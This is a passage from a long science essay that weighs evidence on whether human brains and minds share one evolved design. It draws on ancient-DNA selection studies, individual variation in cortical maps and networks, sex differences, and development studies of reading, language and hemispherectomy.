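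The idea is plausible, but in 2007 it had little else to support it. In *Out of the Armchair*, Bates (2007) objected that Penke and colleagues were arguing from theory when they could have looked for the history of selection in DNA. Researchers can't easily tell from a survey of living people's traits whether a genetic variant is still spreading or has reached a stable balance, but they can tell, at least in part, from the DNA of people who lived thousands of years ago.

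### Ten thousand years of selection in West Eurasia

Akbari and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people who had lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 living people. Migration makes natural selection hard to detect, because when farmers move into a region of hunter-gatherers, the frequencies of thousands of variants change even if none of them is useful. The researchers therefore predicted each variant's frequency from how genetically similar the people were to one another, then tested whether knowing when they lived improved the prediction. If a variant kept becoming more common across many places, by more than ancestry can explain, selection is the likely cause.

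They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection exceeded 99 percent, up from 21 in a study published in 2024. The median advantage was large, at 0.86 percent per generation outside the main immune region. One variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost none to about 20 percent of gene copies in 4,000 years, presumably because it also protected people from some infection.

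Few of these strongly selected variants seem to have much to do with the mind. They account for 5.7 times as much of the heritable variation in blood, immune and inflammatory traits as comparable variants do. For mental, psychiatric and neurological traits the figure is 0.99, which is what chance would produce, and for behavioural traits it is 1.23, which is not clearly above chance. This is a little awkward for Tooby and Cosmides. If the struggle with parasites creates psychological variation as a side effect, one might expect the genes that disease has acted on most strongly to contribute more than their share of it. (It isn't a clean test, because their theory is about selection for rare variants and the study looked for variants that rose or fell steadily.)

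Akbari and colleagues then looked for weaker selection spread over many genes. They used polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people today. The table shows how much some average scores changed over ten thousand years, in standard deviations of the score. The last column shows how many places in the genome the researchers had to leave out before the trend disappeared.

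| Score for | Change in 10,000 years | Places to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 | 79 |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.63 | 584 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 | 825 |
| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 | 449 to 1,056 |
| Household income | +1.12 | 449 to 1,056 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | 449 to 1,056 |

The two results are compatible. When thousands of genes affect a trait, selection can shift the trait's average while acting on most of those genes too weakly to be detected gene by gene.

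Readers have good reason to be suspicious of findings like these. Earlier studies had reported 38 places in the genome under selection outside the main immune region, but 20 of them did not hold up, mostly because the earlier methods had not fully removed the effects of migration. Correcting for migration also eliminated what would otherwise have been an overwhelming change in this study's score for height. The trend for schooling, however, reappeared when Akbari and colleagues took the weights from studies of East Asians, whose migrations were unrelated to those of ancient Europe. It also reappeared, though much more weakly, with weights from comparisons within families.

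It is unclear which traits selection favoured. Neolithic villagers had no household incomes or intelligence test scores for selection to act on. The weights used in the genetic scores come from industrialised societies, and the same variants may have had quite different effects in sheep herders. Variants associated with more schooling today also tend to be associated with a lower risk of traits linked to type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the schooling score as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest, and found the same trend in both. The score for brain volume showed no trend, although brain volume and schooling share some genetic influences.

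A change in a score also predicts a smaller change in the trait. If a score accounts for 10 percent of the variance in a trait, its correlation with the trait is about 0.32. A shift of 0.74 standard deviations in the score then predicts a shift of only 0.23 standard deviations in the trait, if everything else stays the same. The trends in the scores for test results, income and schooling mostly flattened out about 2,000 years ago, and in Iceland selection lowered the schooling score over the past century.

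Still, the results count against the idea that most of this variation is noise, because noise doesn't drift in the same direction for thousands of years. They also count against a stable balance, at least for these genes over this period. Tooby and Cosmides could reply that the psychological differences were by-products of selection on something else, such as metabolism, and the data don't rule that out.

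### Time enough for what?

Evolutionary psychologists have often assumed that ten thousand years is too short for human minds to have changed much. Tooby and Cosmides took a more careful view in 1990. They thought the best threshold for anger was unlikely to be exactly the same everywhere, and allowed that selection might have made populations differ in such thresholds, though only through "very slow" processes.

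Selection changes the frequency of a single variant slowly. If a variant has the median advantage of 0.86 percent, its odds (its frequency divided by that of the alternative) grow about 20-fold in ten thousand years, or about 350 human generations. It can therefore rise from 5 percent of gene copies to roughly half in that time. Ten thousand years is plenty of time to shift the average of a trait influenced by thousands of variants, because small changes in the frequency of many of them are enough.

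Building a new mechanism is much harder. In a population of ten thousand, a new mutation starts as one gene copy in 20,000. With the same advantage, it needs about 1,700 generations, or nearly 50,000 years, to reach 99 percent, and most new mutations die out by chance long before that. A complex adaptation needs many such steps. The steps can overlap, but a mechanism that needed dozens of new genes would not have been finished in ten thousand years.

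Akbari and colleagues' findings are therefore roughly what one would expect from the shared-design claim without the assumption that the settings stayed fixed. Changing the frequencies of existing variants can make people on average more or less prone to psychosis without giving anyone a new part of the mind, though the scores can't show that nobody has one. The findings don't similarly support the near-identity claim, because the data indicate that the settings changed and that the change affected survival or reproduction.

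### Recent selection and living populations

Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending made a much bolder claim in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009). They argued that human evolution had sped up about a hundredfold because farming exposed people to new pressures and growing populations supplied more mutations. They thought populations had diverged as a result, in mind as well as body.

Cochran and Harpending were right that selection has been widespread since farming began. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune and metabolic traits grew stronger in the Bronze Age. But new mutations played a smaller part than one would expect from Cochran and Harpending's argument. About a third of the favoured variants are the original versions of their genes, and another third are mutations some ten times older than they would be if they had spread steadily since they arose. At most a third look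 like new mutations that selection has favoured from the start.

Selection also changed direction. A variant that puts people with two copies at very high risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to a frequency of about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3 percent. If selection this strong had been constant for tens of thousands of years, many variants should be universal in one part of the world and absent from another, but geneticists have found only a handful.

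That agrees with the older finding that about 85 percent of human genetic variation lies within populations. Later work with more markers gave similar results. In *Genetic Structure of Human Populations* (2002), Noah Rosenberg and colleagues found that 93 to 95 percent lies within populations and only 3 to 5 percent between major regions of the world. Yet they could use the same data to group people by region of ancestry without using any information about where those people came from.

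This follows from using many genes at once. Suppose one version of a gene makes up 60 percent of copies in one population and 40 percent in another. Only 4 percent of the variation in that gene is between the populations, and a guess at a person's population from a single copy would be right 60 percent of the time. With a hundred independent genes like this, the guess would be right about 98 percent of the time.

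The hundred genes needn't add up to a difference in any trait, though. If the version more common in the first population raises a trait at fifty of the genes and lowers it equally at the other fifty, the two populations have the same average. Selection can make the genes' effects add up in one direction, as it has for skin colour, so the 85 percent figure can't prove that populations are equal in every respect. But it does make large differences unlikely for traits that selection hasn't pushed in different directions.

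Akbari and colleagues don't show that it has done so for any mental ability. They compared West Eurasians with earlier West Eurasians, and nobody yet knows whether or how the same scores changed elsewhere over that period. Comparing the scores of living populations wouldn't settle the question either. The weights used to calculate the scores come mostly from people of European ancestry, and they predict less well in other populations, where different variants tend to be inherited together and people live in different conditions. To infer a difference in ability from gene frequencies, a researcher would need to know that the variants have the same effects in both populations and to compare people who grew up in the same conditions.

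## How alike are the brains of different adults?

If recombination keeps complex designs nearly universal, any two healthy adults should have brains with the same parts, differing in size, number and strength. Neuroscientists can check this prediction down to the scale their instruments resolve. It holds up well for parts and cell types, but the layout of the cortex, the folded sheet of tissue that covers the brain, varies a good deal more.

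### Parts, cells and layers

Nearly every adult has the same lobes, deep structures and main folds, but the finer details of the cortex differ enough to tell people apart. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) rates from 1 to 5 how well various kinds of brain data identify a person, and gives maps of cortical thickness and curvature a 4. A few healthy volunteers turn out to have no corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres. The recombination argument is compatible with this, since development sometimes goes wrong, and a brain without a callosum lacks part of the common plan rather than following a different one.

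The brain contains more than 3,000 kinds of cell, according to the Allen Institute's *What makes us human?* (2023). In *Interindividual variation in human cortical cell type abundance and expression*, Johansen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023) tested whether different people have the same kinds, using cortical tissue from 75 adults who were having surgery for epilepsy or tumours. They recorded which genes were active in nearly 400,000 cell nuclei and compared each nucleus with a catalogue of 125 cell types built from only a few donors. Nearly all the nuclei matched one of the 125 types. A kind of neuron that only some people had would have matched nothing in the catalogue, but with about 5,300 nuclei per person, the study could have missed a very rare type.

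The proportions of the cells and the activity of their genes did vary between people. Age, sex, ancestry and disease explained only part of this variation. Trygve Bakken, one of the researchers, suggested in The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed* that life experience may explain some of the rest.

Part of the apparent variation in any such study comes from where the surgeon or pathologist happened to cut. To address this, Burger, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-individual variation of cellular and gene-expression properties of the human striatum*, sampled several brain regions from each of 178 deceased donors. Most of the regions were in the striatum, a deep structure involved in movement and motivation. Donors with many astrocytes, a type of support cell, in one region tended to have many in the others. From the variation shared across regions, the researchers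 estimated that at least half of all pairs of people differ 1.2-fold or more in astrocytes and 1.4-fold or more in microglia, the brain's immune cells. Every donor had all the expected cell types.

According to *Quantifying the proportion of different cell types in the human cortex*, neurons make up an average of 34 percent of the cells in the prefrontal cortex, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. About one person in six would therefore have less than 28 percent, though some of the spread must be error in the estimates.

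The cortex also has layers, which differ from area to area in a regular way. Jorstad and colleagues (2023) compared eight areas and found that the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, has an expanded fourth layer with neuron types of its own.

All this agrees with the shared-design claim, but Buller's objection about eyes and stomachs applies to cells too, because other mammals have many of the same types. Burger and colleagues mention one of the two most common classes of interneuron in the striatum. Researchers once thought only primates had this class, but they have since found it in several other mammals.

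### Maps, borders and wiring

The primary visual cortex, or V1, contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring patches of tissue respond to neighbouring places. *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity* reports the size of the central part of this map in 29 people. It ranged from 832 to 1,776 square millimetres per hemisphere, slightly more than twofold, while the surface of the whole hemisphere ranged only from about 80,000 to 120,000 square millimetres. Even the smallest V1 contained a complete map of its half of the visual field, compressed into less tissue.

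Other maps vary more. Tardiff, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual field map size constrains working memory precision*, measured five maps in 24 people. The standard deviation of surface area was 7 percent of the average for the whole cortex and 17 percent for V1, but 52 percent for a map in the parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the head. That map and one in the frontal lobe varied more than eightfold in size between people. Tardiff and colleagues point out that the frontal map is hard to trace, so some of its range may be measurement error.

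The size of a brain map may affect how precisely a person remembers a location. Volunteers saw two dots, waited, and then looked at the place where one dot had been. People with a larger V1 or a larger parietal map tended to make smaller errors (the correlation was −0.41 in both cases). Tardiff and colleagues then simulated the task in artificial networks of 400 to 2,000 units, all with the same design. Random noise made the remembered position drift, but it drifted less in the larger networks because a smaller share of the noise pushed in the direction that changes the memory. The number of units is a good example of what defenders of the shared-design claim mean by a setting, because changing it makes memory more or less precise while the design stays the same.

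Researchers find the borders of visual areas by following the map of the visual field across the cortex. The position represented moves round the visual field and reverses direction at each border. In the textbook layout, the second and third visual areas wrap around V1 in orderly strips. *Variability of visual field maps in human early extrastriate cortex* used maps from 181 people and reports enough departures from this layout to challenge it. Genes cause some of the variation. In the examples from *Heritable functional architecture in human visual cortex*, the borders line up more closely in a pair of identical twins than in a non-identical pair.

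No two brains can have exactly the same connections between individual neurons. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold about 6 billion bits of information. Specifying one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits. Even if the genome did nothing else, it could list the targets of only about 170 million connections, and the brain has something like 100 trillion. Genes can only provide rules for wiring, while chance and experience determine the details, which differ even between identical twins. If people share a design at this level, it consists of those rules. Nobody has mapped every connection in two human brains to compare them.

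### Networks drawn for one person

A functional network is a set of brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. Researchers find these networks with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, usually while volunteers lie still without a task. For years they mostly averaged many people's scans before mapping the networks. If a patch of cortex belongs to a language network in 60 percent of people and to an attention network in the rest, a group map will assign it to language and be wrong about 40 percent of the group.

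Precision functional mapping collects enough data from one person to draw that person's own networks. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* (Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case that used more than 14 hours of scans of a single volunteer. The volunteer had broadly the same networks as the group average, but their shapes and positions were partly unique. A precise map usually takes 40 to 60 minutes of scanning. Hermosillo and colleagues used a quicker method that works with ten minutes, and their atlas now contains 53,273 maps from more than 9,900 people. When they split the scans of ten children in half and drew a map from each half, each child's two maps resembled each other far more than they resembled anyone else's.

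The layouts vary most in association cortex, the regions that combine information from several senses and support planning, language and memory. Yu, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency and stability of individualized cortical functional networks parcellation*, scanned 30 people twice within 48 hours, on two different scanners. They measured how well two maps of a network overlap with the Dice coefficient,

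2 × (area in both maps) / (area in map A + area in map B)

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The table gives the average for some of the networks in one hemisphere.

| Network | Same person, two scans | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Movement and touch in the hand | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Attention (posterior dorsal) | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Default (active when the mind wanders) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
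| Frontoparietal (ventrolateral) | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Frontoparietal (dorsolateral) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Limbic (temporal) | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Maps of the visual network from two different people match almost as well as maps from two scans of the same person. For the dorsolateral frontoparietal network, which takes part in planning and reasoning, two people's maps share only about half their area. Some of that mismatch is noise, since two scans of the same person don't match perfectly either. In the limbic network, noise seems to hide any individual pattern.

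Brain activity during a task follows the same gradient. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in the neural architecture in semantic processing*, analyzed scans of 97 adults listening to short stories and arithmetic problems. Differences between people increased from the regions that process sound to those that process meaning.

The finding that everybody has the same networks is less certain than it sounds, because some of the methods can only detect networks that are already known. The quick method used by Hermosillo and colleagues compares each point on the cortex with a template for each known network and assigns it to the closest, even if the person has a network nobody else has. They also ran a method that looks for clusters in each person's data without templates. The two methods produced very similar maps of how often each point belongs to the frontoparietal network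 (a correlation of 0.95). This is reassuring, though a small or unusual network could still be missed. When they compared two groups of about 3,000 children, the same kind of map correlated at 0.9996. This correlation is almost no evidence of how alike the children are, because averages over thousands of people barely change from sample to sample, however much the people vary.

### Picking a person out of a group

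If each adult's brain layout is stable and individual, a scan should reveal whose brain it is. Emily Finn, Xilin Shen and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 126 healthy young adults. In this method, researchers divide the brain into regions and calculate how closely the activity of each pair of regions is correlated, which gives 64,620 "connections" for 360 regions. They then compare a person's pattern on one day with everyone's pattern from another day and pick the closest match. *Characterizing changes to individual-specific brain signature with age* reports that Finn and colleagues picked the right person about 93 percent of the time using the whole brain, and Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd* gives their best accuracy as 99 percent. Finn told Discover Magazine that scans of one brain doing two different things always look more alike than scans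 of two brains doing the same thing.

The association networks again distinguish people best. In *Brain fingerprints along the language hierarchy*, people could be identified from the auditory network alone 15 to 48 percent of the time, depending on what they were listening to, and from the default network 44 to 74 percent of the time. Identification from the frontoparietal network was the most accurate. But *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome* (Byrge and Kennedy, 2019) found that as few as 40 of the 64,620 connections were enough to identify people, and that no particular connections or networks were necessary.

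The correlations behind these identifications suggest that different people's brains work in largely similar ways. In *The Healthy Brain Network Serial Scanning Initiative*, two scans of the same person correlated at 0.60 on average, and scans of different people at 0.45. If the differences between one person's scans are just noise, the standard correction is to divide the second figure by the first, which puts the correlation between two people's underlying patterns at about 0.74. The method can still tell people apart because it needs only a small, consistent difference between them.

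The identifying features may also matter little for behaviour. In *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems*, Mantwill, Gell and colleagues (2022) identified 97 percent of 339 people from their brain connections. The connections that identified people overlapped with those that predicted their test scores no more than expected by chance. The identifying connections alone failed to predict intelligence, vocabulary or grip strength.

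Pernet and colleagues object to the word "identification" here. Matching two anonymous scans shows that they came from the same person, but not who that person is, because there is no public register of brain scans to compare them with. On a five-point scale, they rated connectivity patterns 4 for singling a person out but 2 for revealing who the person is.

### Reading one brain with a model of others

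The same information could be in slightly different places in two brains. To allow for this, a 2011 study by James Haxby and colleagues aligned the brain activity of 21 people who had watched the same feature film. The researchers treated the activity of 1,000 small cubes of each person's brain tissue as coordinates, so each moment of the film became a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the whole film became a cloud of points. They then rotated the clouds until the points for the same moments lined up as closely as possible. After this alignment, a program trained on other people's brain activity could identify what kind of picture a person was looking at about as well as one trained on that person's own.

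A rotation changes the direction of each point but not the distances between points. The viewers therefore shared a pattern of similarities. If faces and houses produced very different activity in one viewer, they did so in the others too, even where the tissue involved was in a slightly different spot.

Bannert and Bartels (2025), in *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific*, matched the brains of 15 people by how their visual areas responded to different positions in the visual field. They then trained a program on some of these people's responses to colours and used it to predict which colour another person was seeing. The program did better than chance, although it had no data on that person's responses to colour. Earlier studies had decoded colour from a person's own previous scans, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict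 what color you're seeing*. Different colours produced stronger responses in different parts of each visual area's map of the visual field, and these biases were the same across people. Bannert and Bartels suspect a functional or evolutionary pressure behind this but don't yet know what it is, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*.

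The experiment was small, covering three colours at two levels of brightness in people with normal colour vision. But even a perfect version with thousands of people would leave open whether red looks the same to all of them, as Bannert acknowledged in Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way*. The program learns which brain activity goes with which light on the screen, but it gets no information about what the experience is like, because nobody can measure that separately. Concluding that people's experiences are similar requires assuming that similar brain activity produces similar experiences. Many philosophers and neuroscientists would accept that assumption, but they could still disagree about how similar the activity has to be. Functional MRI can show only coarse similarity, because it averages over millimetres of tissue containing a great many neurons.

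### Female and male brains

Tooby and Cosmides expected women and men to have partly different mental designs, which is a reason to look for two types of brain. In *Dump the "dimorphism"* (2021), Lise Eliot and colleagues reviewed three decades of research and found that men's brains are about 11 percent larger than women's on average. They argued that size accounts for most of the other replicated differences, such as men's higher ratio of white matter to grey. Once size was taken into account, sex explained only about 1 percent of the variation in brain structure.

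Some newer data also show few differences between the sexes. In the study by Tardiff and colleagues, the men had more cortex than the women, but none of the five maps differed reliably in size between the sexes. Burger and colleagues found no cell type whose abundance depended on sex. They found thousands of differences in gene activity related to age, but few related to sex.

Daphna Joel and colleagues had made a different argument in 2015, using scans of more than 1,400 brains. They looked at the features that differed most between the sexes. At most 8 percent of people had all of these features towards the same end of the range, female or male. Far more had some features at each end, and Joel and colleagues called such brains mosaics.

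Critics replied that computers can tell the sexes apart. Keller, Sun and colleagues (2025) did so in *Reproducible sex differences in personalised functional network topography in youth*, using individual network maps of 6,437 children aged nine and ten. Their program correctly identified the sex of about 87 percent of children whose maps were not used to train it. It relied mainly on association networks, including the frontoparietal and default networks. Yet no region or network was larger in all members of one sex.

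The two results don't conflict, because many small differences can together indicate a person's sex, just as many small genetic differences can indicate a person's region of ancestry. If 130 independent features each differed between the sexes by an average of a fifth of a standard deviation, a guess of someone's sex based on all of them would be right about 87 percent of the time, although almost nobody would have all 130 features more typical of the same sex. Accurate classification shows that the differences are real and numerous, but it doesn't show that they are large or that brains come in two kinds.

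It is harder to say whether such programs are really detecting brain size. Eliot and colleagues thought that most of them were, and that they did badly on people from other populations. Keller and colleagues corrected for age, scanning site and head movement, and they cite other work that found no systematic connection between sex differences in functional organisation and surface area. Their result also replicated an earlier one from a Philadelphia sample. But they trained and tested each program within one American study, so they haven't answered the objection about other populations.

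Neither side has found a network that only one sex has. At the scale of a brain scan, then, women and men seem to share one design with somewhat different settings. This is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's argument, which allows a sex difference in design but doesn't require one in any particular organ. A mechanism for choosing a mate could also depend on a cluster of cells too small for a scanner to detect.

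### From brains to minds

The differences described so far mostly predict how people think and behave only poorly, which limits how much they matter to psychology. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Scott Marek and colleagues used scans of almost 50,000 people to correlate features of the brain with test scores and psychiatric symptoms. The median correlation was 0.01. The top 1 percent of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that held up in a second sample was 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3 percent of the variation.

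A study needs about 2,200 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 at the usual significance threshold, and about 300 for a correlation of 0.16. The typical study had used about 25, and in a group that small a correlation of 0.5 can appear by chance. The result for memory and map size came from 24 people, so its correlation of −0.41 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about −0.7.

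Several researchers thought that Marek and colleagues were too pessimistic. Tamas Spisak, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager replied in 2023 that models that combine information from the whole brain can give replicable results with a few hundred people. Such models predict better than single features, though still not well. Mantwill and colleagues predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with a correlation of 0.22. *Performing group-level functional image analyses based on homologous functional regions* reported a correlation of 0.30 using a method that first located the corresponding regions in each individual. These correlations correspond to 5 and 9 percent of the variation. Mantwill and colleagues predicted grip strength better (0.44) than any mental ability they tested, perhaps because men tend to have a stronger grip and the scans contain information about sex.

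The people in these studies differed a great deal in their scores, and the scans did not account for most of those differences. The tiny correlations therefore don't show that differences between brains hardly matter, as a defender of the near-identity claim might argue. The scores may depend on wiring too fine for a scanner to detect, or on combinations of features that nobody has found yet. Differently arranged brains may also do the same job equally well, as people with large and small visual maps both see the whole visual field. If so, some of the visible variation is minor, and near-identity would be closer to the truth about minds than about brains.

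Adult brains differ too much to support the near-identity claim well. Areas can differ twofold or eightfold in size, and reasoning networks can overlap by half, which are large differences to a surgeon deciding where to cut. The shared-design claim is much better supported, because researchers keep finding the same cells, areas and networks in different amounts and places. But the evidence for it stops at about the scale where the most interesting psychological mechanisms would be. For example, a scan can locate the frontoparietal network, but nobody knows what a mechanism for jealousy would look like on a scan.

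## How much of the likeness depends on development and experience?

The adults whose brains shared cell types, areas and networks also had much of their experience in common. They grew up with light, faces and speech, and most went to school. A design that all adults share could therefore come from shared genes, shared experience or both, and scans of typical adults can't show which. To find out, researchers have to study brains that have had little experience, have had very unusual experience, or lost tissue early in life.

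### Growth over a lifetime

*Brain charts for the human lifespan* (Bethlehem, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2022) uses 123,984 scans of 101,457 people to draw growth charts for the brain, like the ones doctors use for children's height. The scans cover ages from 115 days after conception to 100 years. The brain reaches about 80 percent of its maximum size by age three, but its parts peak in size at very different ages.

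| Measure | Age at peak (years) |
|---|---|
| Average thickness of the cortex | 1.7 |
| Grey matter in the cortex | 5.9 |
| Surface area of the cortex | 11 |
| Grey matter below the cortex | 14.4 |
| White matter (the long-distance wiring) | 28.7 |

Sensory areas of the cortex tend to reach their maximum volume early, and association areas later, up to about age ten. Association areas also vary most in layout between adults. Slow growth gives experience more time to affect these areas, though the timing alone doesn't show that experience does so.

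The charts rank people against others of the same age and sex on measures such as the amount of grey matter, and people mostly kept a similar rank from one scan to the next. However, only about a tenth of the data came from people scanned more than once. Twin data showed that genes influence this rank. Conditions before birth apparently do too, since people born early or underweight had lower average ranks. The sample came mostly from Europe and North America, so the charts are weaker evidence about the whole species than the sample's size suggests.

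The brain's wiring changes in different ways at different ages. Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, used scans that trace nerve fibres in 4,216 people aged up to 90. They divided each brain into 90 regions and measured, among other things, how many steps it takes to get from one region to another. Routes grew longer on average until about age nine, shorter until about 32, and longer again after that. The pattern of change shifted again at about 66 and 83, but without changing direction.

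These ages are uncertain. Mousley and colleagues ran the analysis with 968 combinations of settings and chose the ages that came up most often. Age nine came up 241 times, but age 66 came up only 44 times. Only 93 people were older than 83, and the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. At every age, though, the networks combined tight local clusters with short routes between distant regions. The turning points are changes in how strongly a brain shows such properties. Measures this general could not detect a part of the brain that only children or only adults have.

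### The same networks from birth?

Maps of individual people's brain networks are better suited to finding such a part. In *Towards personalized precision functional mapping in infancy*, Moore, Hermosillo and colleagues (2024) mapped the networks of 40 sleeping babies aged 5 to 45 days. They found all the major adult networks in individual babies, with a somewhat different layout in each baby.

However, they were looking for adult networks. They made their templates by recording what the locations of 14 adult networks were connected to in 69 other newborns. Like the quick method of Hermosillo and colleagues, theirs could not have found a network missing from the templates, such as one that only babies have. Other evidence doesn't depend on functional templates. According to the review *Multiscale brain development across the human lifespan*, when researchers group regions of the newborn cortex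 by similarity of shape and tissue, the groups line up with known functional systems.

Tu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Commonality and variability in functional networks in children under 5 years old*, derived networks from scans of 72 children aged two and three instead of using adult templates. They found 23 networks, most of which had a clear adult counterpart. A few in the prefrontal and temporal cortex did not, perhaps because they merge into other networks later. If so, toddlers' brains differ from adults' partly in which networks they contain. Each child's layout was already fairly stable. Among 49 children scanned at two and again at three, every child's two maps resembled each other more than they resembled other children's maps on average.

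By the early school years, children's brain networks are laid out much like adults'. Rai, Godfrey and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Network Topography in Pre-adolescent Children and Adults Using Naturalistic Precision fMRI*, compared 24 children aged six to eight with one parent each, using an hour of usable data per person. No network differed reliably in size between children and adults, and few borders were in different places. The main difference was that activity within each network was less closely correlated in the children.

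In four association networks, children's maps were slightly more like their own parent's than like other adults'. Shared genes could explain this resemblance, but so could a shared home, since parents usually raise their own children.

Maps of brain networks vary more among older people than among young adults. Hughes, Krendl and colleagues (2026) found this in *Individualized mapping of functional brain networks in older adulthood*, which compared 112 young adults with 176 people aged 60 to 92. Decades of different lives or uneven ageing could explain the difference. The method may also account for part of it, because the templates came from adults with an average age of 29 and may fit older brains less well. But the variation was not just noise, because 26 of 30 older people scanned again after about two years had maps more like their own earlier map than like anyone else's.

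A person seems to keep broadly the same brain networks from early childhood to old age. That doesn't show what the areas within those networks do, or whether they would do it without the usual experience.

### A region for written words

Reading is a good test because it is certain that humans did not evolve a mechanism for it. Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last two centuries. That is far too little time to evolve a mechanism that needs many new genes.

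Literate people have a patch of cortex that responds more strongly to written words than to other images. It is on the underside of the left hemisphere, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. The neuroscientists Laurent Cohen and Stanislas Dehaene named it the visual word form area in 2000. It is in a similar place in readers of English and Chinese. Damage to it can leave adults unable to recognise words at a glance, although they can still speak and write.

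In 2010, Dehaene and colleagues published brain scans of 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten had never learned to read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The patch of visual cortex that responds to written words responded more strongly in better readers, including those who had learned as adults. It also responded a little less to faces in people who could read, possibly because words had taken over some of the space.

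Dehaene proposes that reading takes over cortex that is already good at recognising small, detailed shapes and already well connected to language areas. A 2016 study by Zeynep Saygin and colleagues supports the claim about connections. They scanned children at five, before the children could read, and again at eight. A child's brain connections at five predicted where the word region would be at eight. Genes and early development seem to determine where the region forms, while reading lessons seem to determine what it does.

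Calling this region an evolved mechanism would be wrong, even though a scientist who had scanned only university students would find the usual reasons for doing so. The region would appear in nearly all of the students, in the same place each time, and it would have one clear function and be necessary for one particular ability.

Spoken and signed language are harder to test because almost every child encounters one or the other. The exceptions include some deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, and who don't encounter a language they can use until years later. *Restricted language access during childhood affects adult brain structure in selective language regions* (2023) reports differences in the thickness and volume of two left-hemisphere language regions in adults with this history. The later they had begun to learn American Sign Language, the less accurately they judged whether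 its sentences were grammatical (correlation −0.65). The language system doesn't develop fully without exposure to language, whatever genes contribute to it.

### Missing tissue

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. If genes assigned each function to a fixed piece of cortex, the child would permanently lose the functions assigned to that hemisphere. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, scanned six adults who had this operation in childhood. All six had the usual networks in the remaining hemisphere, and connections within it were as strong as in the comparison group. In almost all of them, activity in different networks was more closely correlated than usual. Kliemann and colleagues took the results as support for a shared set of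 networks that underlies human thought, and suggested that the brain might reorganise through the extra communication between networks.

The extra communication doesn't depend on a young brain. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, found it in a middle-aged man who had lost the use of one hemisphere after a stroke in adulthood.

It is also risky to infer from a normal-looking network that it is doing its normal job. When surgeons disconnect a hemisphere but leave it in place, it keeps its blood supply but loses nearly all contact with the senses, the body and the other hemisphere. A conference abstract, *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere after hemispherotomy*, reports that activity in such a hemisphere still falls into the usual networks, though less distinctly. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) likewise found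 activity of the default network there. A hemisphere in that condition can't be planning a meal or following a conversation in any ordinary sense. (These hemispheres had normal connections before the operation, so they don't show that networks can form without input.)

The evidence is better for language, because researchers can test the ability itself. *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas* (Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman, EG, who has no left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke around the time of her birth. In most people that lobe is essential for understanding language. EG found out at 25 that hers was missing, when doctors scanned her during treatment for depression. She has a graduate degree, scored at the 98th percentile on a test of verbal ability, and learned Russian well enough to dream in it.

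To find her language areas, the researchers compared her brain activity when she read sentences and when she read strings of made-up words. Her right hemisphere contained a language network much like the one other people have in the left. Her left frontal lobe was intact and responded normally to arithmetic, but it didn't respond to language, either then or three years later. Tuckute and colleagues concluded that frontal language areas develop only if there are language areas in the temporal lobe on the same side. This is a single case, but if they are right, frontal cortex comes to process language through its connections to other areas, and genes alone don't reserve part of it for that role.

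A later study of EG, *The cerebellum specializes for language even in the absence of contralateral neocortical inputs* (2026), found a language region in the right half of her cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Each half of the cerebellum is connected mainly to the opposite half of the cortex, and EG's left cortex has no language areas, so this region lacked its usual source of language input. The study replicated its findings in a person born without a left hemisphere. So some specialisations depend on input from a particular neighbouring area, while others can develop without their usual input.

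### Visual cortex without vision

In people born blind, the primary visual cortex never receives signals from the eyes. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that it became active when people who had been blind since early life read Braille. To test whether this activity contributed to reading or was only a side effect, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted the area with magnetic pulses in 1997. The pulses caused blind people to make mistakes in reading Braille, but did not have this effect on sighted people identifying raised letters by touch. In 2011, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind also respond to spoken language.

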